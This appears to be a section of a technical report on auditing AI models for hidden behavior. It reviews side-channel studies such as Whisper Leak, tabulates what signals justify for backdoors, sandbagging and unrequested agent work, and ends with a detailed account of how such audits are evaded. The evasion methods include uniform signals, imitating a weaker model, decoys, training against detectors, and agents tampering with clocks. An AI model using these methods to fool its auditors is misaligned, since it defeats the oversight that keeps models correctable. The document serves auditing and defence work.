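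In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs, running each 32 times. Several earlier studies had split recordings of such runs at random, so the same program could appear in both the training and the test data. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with testing only on programs absent from the training data. The table gives F1 scores in percent for three of their six classifiers.

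| Classifier | Single trial, familiar programs | Single trial, new programs | Average of 1,000 repetitions, familiar | Average of 1,000 repetitions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| AdaBoost | 75.0 | 70.3 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| Neural network | 78.8 | 35.7 | 74.0 | 73.7 |

The neural network's collapse on new programs was not typical, judging by the averages. New programs mainly made the results less consistent. For instance, the standard deviation of the random forest's score was 1.8 times as large.

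The error rates were a more serious problem. In the single trial on new programs, the random forest caught 78.4 percent of the malware, and 84.4 percent of the programs it flagged were malware. Half of the programs were malware, so the false-positive rate was about 14.5 percent and the likelihood ratio about 5.4. If only 1 percent of programs were malicious, a flagged program would have about a 5 percent chance of being malware.

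Zhou and colleagues estimated that such a detector would flag 264 of the 1,323 programs in a standard Windows installation, but they mixed up two error rates. They used a *false discovery rate* of 20 percent, which is the share of flags that are wrong, as if it were the *false-positive rate*, which is the share of innocent programs flagged. A false-positive rate of 14.5 percent would give about 192 false alarms, which is still far too many.

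Researchers hid ransomware in the text editor Notepad++, where it encrypted one picture every five seconds. Five of the six classifiers never correctly flagged it, and the sixth was right about half the time. The classifiers relied on hardware performance counters, which can register encryption but not whether the user or an attacker holds the key. A count of reasoning tokens likewise doesn't show what the reasoning was for.

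Later reviews were also skeptical. Das, Werner and colleagues, in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*, examined 41 security papers and found that only four acknowledged that the counts vary between identical runs. Their own classifiers had average F1 scores of 87 to 89 percent on balanced data, yet they judged the counters too fragile for a detector to rely on alone. Zhu, Yarom and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reached a similar conclusion about detectors for attacks that spy through shared processor memory. In the 2024 comparison by Zeraatkar and colleagues, which also used equal numbers of malicious and harmless samples, a neural network was 82 percent accurate with 16 counters and 77 percent with two.

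Counters can detect some threats. KAUST's *Hardware-based Malware Detectors Actually Work* (2022) cites their use in protecting power grids and in Intel's threat detection technology, which Microsoft's antivirus software uses. Microsoft's *Hardware-based threat defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) describes malware that injected a cryptocurrency miner into Windows Notepad. Processor use jumped to its maximum and stayed there. The antivirus software blocked the program by combining that signal with other evidence, such as the injection. Microsoft gives no error rates for this method.

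The ransomware and the miner both hid in a text editor, but the miner had to use a lot of computing power to earn money. Similarly, an AI agent needs a lot of computing power to mine cryptocurrency but not to copy a password file.

### What each signal justifies

The grades in this table are judgments based on the published tests. "Nothing" means innocent causes produce the signal too often for it to change anyone's mind. "A closer look" means the signal is worth a follow-up test, even if most flags are false. A firm conclusion applies only to the stated fact, and none of these signals establishes intent on its own.

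| Hidden behavior | Signal | What it justifies | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | One slow or long answer | Nothing | Repeat with matched controls in random order |
| Backdoor | A phrase repeatedly changes the answer's length | A closer look | Try synonyms, and run the same prompts on a clean version of the model |
| Backdoor | A long run of very confident tokens | A closer look | Add a different task to the prompt, check for memorized text, and remove any outside instructions |
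| Backdoor | Unusual activations on an unfamiliar topic | Nothing | Measure harmless prompts on the same topic, then remove phrases one at a time |
| Backdoor | A meaningless phrase switches on a specific harmful behavior across many prompts, but not in a clean version | Firm conclusion that the model has a backdoor | Examine the training data to separate deliberate planting from accident |
| Sandbagging | A low score or skipped working | Nothing | Require written steps, and compare with models of similar measured ability |
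| Sandbagging | A deception probe exceeds its threshold | A closer look | Test honest models with similar habits on the same tasks |
| Sandbagging | A large gain after training on one demonstration | Firm conclusion about ability, if the gain holds on new problems that the demonstration could not have taught | Give honest models the same training; look separately for evidence of motive |
| Unwritten reasoning | A high or low token count | Nothing | Vary the difficulty while keeping the subject the same |
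| Unwritten reasoning | A correct answer to a hard problem with no visible steps | A closer look | Change the numbers and remove possible hints |
| Unwritten reasoning | Success on new problems with many dependent steps and no written work | Firm conclusion about ability | Change one suspected influence, such as a company's name, and see whether the answer changes |
| Unrequested work | Unexplained GPU hours | A closer look | Match them to processes, failed jobs and network connections |
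| Unrequested work | Outputs that don't match a rerun of the declared model | A closer look | Check the seed, settings and software for faults, then rerun with known-good software |
| Unrequested work | Logged commands that match independent network records | Firm conclusion that the agent did the work | Check the full prompts and permissions to see whether anyone asked for it |

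## How hidden behavior can escape these tests, and what remains hard to hide

A model can pass all of these tests and still have a hidden behavior. The behavior may leave no trace in the signal that the auditor measures, or someone may have made that signal the same with and without the behavior. The model may imitate a model that has no hidden behavior. Decoys may also cause so many false alarms that the auditor stops trusting the test.

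### Four kinds of evasion

Some hidden behavior doesn't affect resource use, so even more precise timing would not reveal it. For example, a backdoor might only change `verify=True` to `verify=False`. The model's activations must differ somewhere, but they may still look ordinary if the backdoor works through circuits the model already uses. In theory, someone can even plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

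Making a signal uniform removes the difference the auditor is looking for. A service can make its timing or network traffic uniform without changing the model.

A model that imitates another model produces a signal that would be normal for the other model. Cedar, a sandbagging model, did this by copying a smaller model's probabilities. A model trained against an activation detector can also learn to defeat it.

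Decoys raise a test's false-positive rate without changing the hidden behavior. In the auditing game, a harmless habit such as using double negatives was enough to draw suspicion. Suppose a probe catches 88 percent of sandbagging runs, the prior probability of sandbagging is 10 percent, and decoys raise the probe's false-positive rate from 2 to 20 percent. The probability that a flagged run is sandbagging then falls from 83 to 33 percent.

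Privacy research has the best measurements of how well uniform signals hide activity and how much overhead they add, because services have a legitimate reason to hide their traffic patterns from eavesdroppers.

### Whisper Leak

Most services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the text of each piece but not its size or arrival time. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* tested whether an eavesdropper could use these two signals to recognize the topic of a conversation.

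The researchers prepared 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added extra spaces to the prompts so that caching would not affect the timing. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognize the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes, arrival times or both, and tested them on versions of the question that were not in the training data.

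The results are areas under the *precision-recall curve*. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the true-positive rate. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier would score 100 percent, and guessing would score about 50 percent here.

The best classifier scored at least 98 percent on 13 of the 28 models, above 97 percent on 17, and lowest on Amazon's Nova Lite, at 71 percent. (The paper's text puts 17 models above 98 percent, but its table does not.) Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, classifiers scored 100 percent using sizes alone and at most 64 percent using times alone.

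The researchers also projected how the attack would perform if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. In this projection, the eavesdropper catches a fifth of the target conversations for 17 models, with no false alarms. But the published figures are consistent with a test set of only about 2,343 innocent conversations, a fifth of the total. A single false alarm in a set that small would cut the projected precision at 50 percent recall from 100 to 10.5 percent, the figure reported for four models.

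They then tried three defenses. The last column is an inference from how each one works.

| Defense | Score before | Score after | Cost | What a customer auditing the model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet (GPT-4o mini on Azure) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets | Nothing, because the customer can decrypt the packets and discard the padding |
| Sending tokens in groups of five (GPT-4o mini) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts | The timing of individual tokens |
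| Injecting fake packets (GPT-4o mini) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic | Nothing, because the customer can discard the fake packets |

None of the defenses removed the leak. The researchers chose GPT-4o mini as a hard case because it leaked badly and resisted the defenses. For most other models, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk, but Claude 3 Haiku already sent about six tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 91 percent on it. In a test that used only packet sizes, injecting fake packets lowered the attack's score on Grok 3 mini from 90 to 72 percent.

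Microsoft notified providers in June 2025. By October, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes, while some other providers declined or never replied. Microsoft says in its announcement of *Whisper Leak* that the random text on Azure weakens the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk.

We can't tell from the data whether that is right. Two unprotected models with scores of 91 and 93 percent had a projected precision of 100 percent at 5 percent recall, but only 2.3 percent at 10 percent recall. Again, a single false alarm would explain the difference.

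### The price of better hiding

Stronger protection against eavesdroppers is possible but greatly increases the amount of data sent. Wei and colleagues, who identified medical questions from the packets that speculative decoding produces, padded every packet to 1,024 bytes. This cut their attack's accuracy to 2 percent, the level of guessing, but made the content of the packets 230 times larger. Adding up to 48 random bytes instead made it only five to eight times larger, and lowered the attack's accuracy from 100 to 27 percent against the decoding method that leaked most.

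Collecting the output of 20 decoding steps before sending it reduced accuracy against the same method to 52 percent. If each step takes 0.02 seconds, users would get new text only every 0.4 seconds.

Older defenses for web browsing also add delay and use extra bandwidth. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) cites a test on the Tor anonymity network in which a strong defense called Tamaraw increased delay by 78 percent and had a bandwidth overhead of 135 percent. Defenses with less overhead often disguise mainly one property of the traffic, and *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) notes that an attacker may then use the others, such as timing when a defense hides only size.

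A defense may also cover only part of the route to the user. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI and Google run themselves. Many other companies build their own chatbots on a vendor's model. Even if the vendor pads or groups the tokens it sends them, their websites may pass the tokens on to users one at a time without padding. In the other six arrangements, some of them simulated, the researchers could identify which of ten medical or legal topics a conversation was about with 73 to 98 percent accuracy.

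### Hiding the time a computation takes

A service can hide timing more thoroughly than packet sizes, because every answer passes through a gateway that the service controls. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) uses the gateway to stop customers from discovering one another's prompts through a shared cache. The server still uses the cache at full speed, but if a customer tries several continuations of the same sensitive opening in quick succession, the gateway delays the answers long enough to look like cache misses. It delays every token of an answer by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens don't change.

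On Llama 3 8B, the median wait for the first token after a sensitive prompt was 150 milliseconds for an ordinary user and 418 milliseconds during an attack. On a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the defense cut one attack's success rate from 92.4 to 0.2 percent. Even with 20 timings per prompt, a classifier could barely distinguish hits from misses under the defense, with an AUROC of 0.53 compared with 0.96 without it.

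Mirage delays only suspicious requests so that other requests keep the speed gained from caching. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that caching can shorten the wait for the first token by up to 73 percent, and points out that delaying every cached answer would lose most of this gain. Giving each user a separate cache also closes the leak, but in the paper's tests it lengthened the wait by 8 to 39 percent on a 70-billion-parameter model.

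These results imply that a customer's timings can reflect the gateway's policy instead of the model's computation. But a gateway can only add time, so to hide a second of extra reasoning on suspicious prompts, a service would have to delay comparable answers by a second too. Mirage also leaves the token count unchanged.

### When privacy removes evidence

Privacy defenses can also hide evidence from outside auditors, and how much they hide depends on what the auditor can observe. Only token grouping and gateway delays hide evidence from a customer who sends the test prompts, but all of these defenses hide evidence from an investigator, such as a network monitor, who sees only encrypted traffic.

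A defense that detects probing may also flag an audit as an attack. An auditor who sends many variations of one sensitive prompt behaves much like the attackers Mirage is designed to stop, so Mirage may delay the auditor's answers too.

A service can protect privacy and still allow audits by making its public traffic uniform and letting an auditor, bound by confidentiality, read the processing times and token counts recorded on its servers. The auditor then depends on the provider's cooperation and needs some way to check the provider's records.

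### What remains hard to hide

A model's identity is hard to conceal because it affects many properties of the traffic at once. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten open models. A classifier identified the model with 97.7 percent accuracy. In a smaller comparison, its accuracy was 95.7 percent, and removing either all the timing features or all the packet-size features did not change that. The pattern of bursts in the traffic contained much of the same information.

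The classifier could tell apart two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base. A similar test might therefore reveal that a provider has swapped one model for another, if the auditor has recordings of both from the same serving system. Simple countermeasures made the classifier less accurate but did not defeat it. Rewording the prompts, for example, lowered accuracy from 93.2 to 69.5 percent, while guessing would score 10 percent.

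Teams of agents also leave a recognizable traffic pattern, because different tasks require different sequences of requests and pauses. Using all the traffic features, the classifier identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with about 85 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 54 to 59 percent without size information, and 66.5 to 78 percent with traffic from only one member of the team.

An auditor looking for unrequested work would have a harder job than this classifier, which was trained on labeled examples of every task it might encounter. The classifier's accuracy also fell from 83 percent to 52 percent when the agents in the test coordinated differently from those in the training data.

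Liu and colleagues prove that some leakage is unavoidable in systems that put efficiency first. For two equally likely activities, they show that the best possible observer has an accuracy of at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho\,(\Delta - 2LC)}{4} .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two activities' averages for some traffic statistic, before the network or any defense distorts it. $LC$ is the most this distortion can shift either average, and $\rho$ is the share of the remaining difference that the observer can measure. With $\Delta = 1$, $LC = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the accuracy is at least 62 percent. An observer can also combine small leaks. A majority vote over 101 independent observations, each 62 percent accurate, would be right about 99 percent of the time.

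The guarantee no longer holds if the distortion is large enough, which in the example means when $LC$ reaches 0.5. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out perfect hiding by a service that accepts any amount of added delay and bandwidth. It also doesn't help detect behavior that leaves resource use unchanged, because $\Delta$ is then zero and repeated measurements have no difference to accumulate.

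### What evasion requires, and how to prevent it

To evade a test deliberately, someone needs to know what it measures, train the model against it, or control the measuring instrument.

Developers can make the first two harder by keeping some detectors, thresholds and test prompts unpublished and out of training. If training penalizes a model whenever a detector fires, the signal may disappear while the behavior remains, so a later negative result from that detector is weak evidence that the behavior is gone. The obfuscated backdoor largely evaded the Mahalanobis detector it was trained against, but not functional attribution, which wasn't used in its training. This protection is weaker if an attacker controls the training, because the attacker can guess what kinds of detector an auditor might use.

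A particular danger with agents is that they may be able to control the instruments used to measure them. Chu and colleagues assume in their security analysis that nobody tampers with the operating system's clock. An auditor can't assume this if the suspect agent has administrator rights on the machine, but can avoid the problem by using power meters, firewalls and clocks that the agent can't reach.

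Interventions make imitation harder to sustain. For example, training on one correct demonstration was enough to undo Cedar's imitation. To pass such tests, an imitation has to keep working under changes its designer may not have anticipated, such as new numbers in a problem or a wrong hint in place of a leaked answer. Interventions help less with a backdoor whose trigger the auditor doesn't know, because the altered model may also behave normally until the trigger appears.
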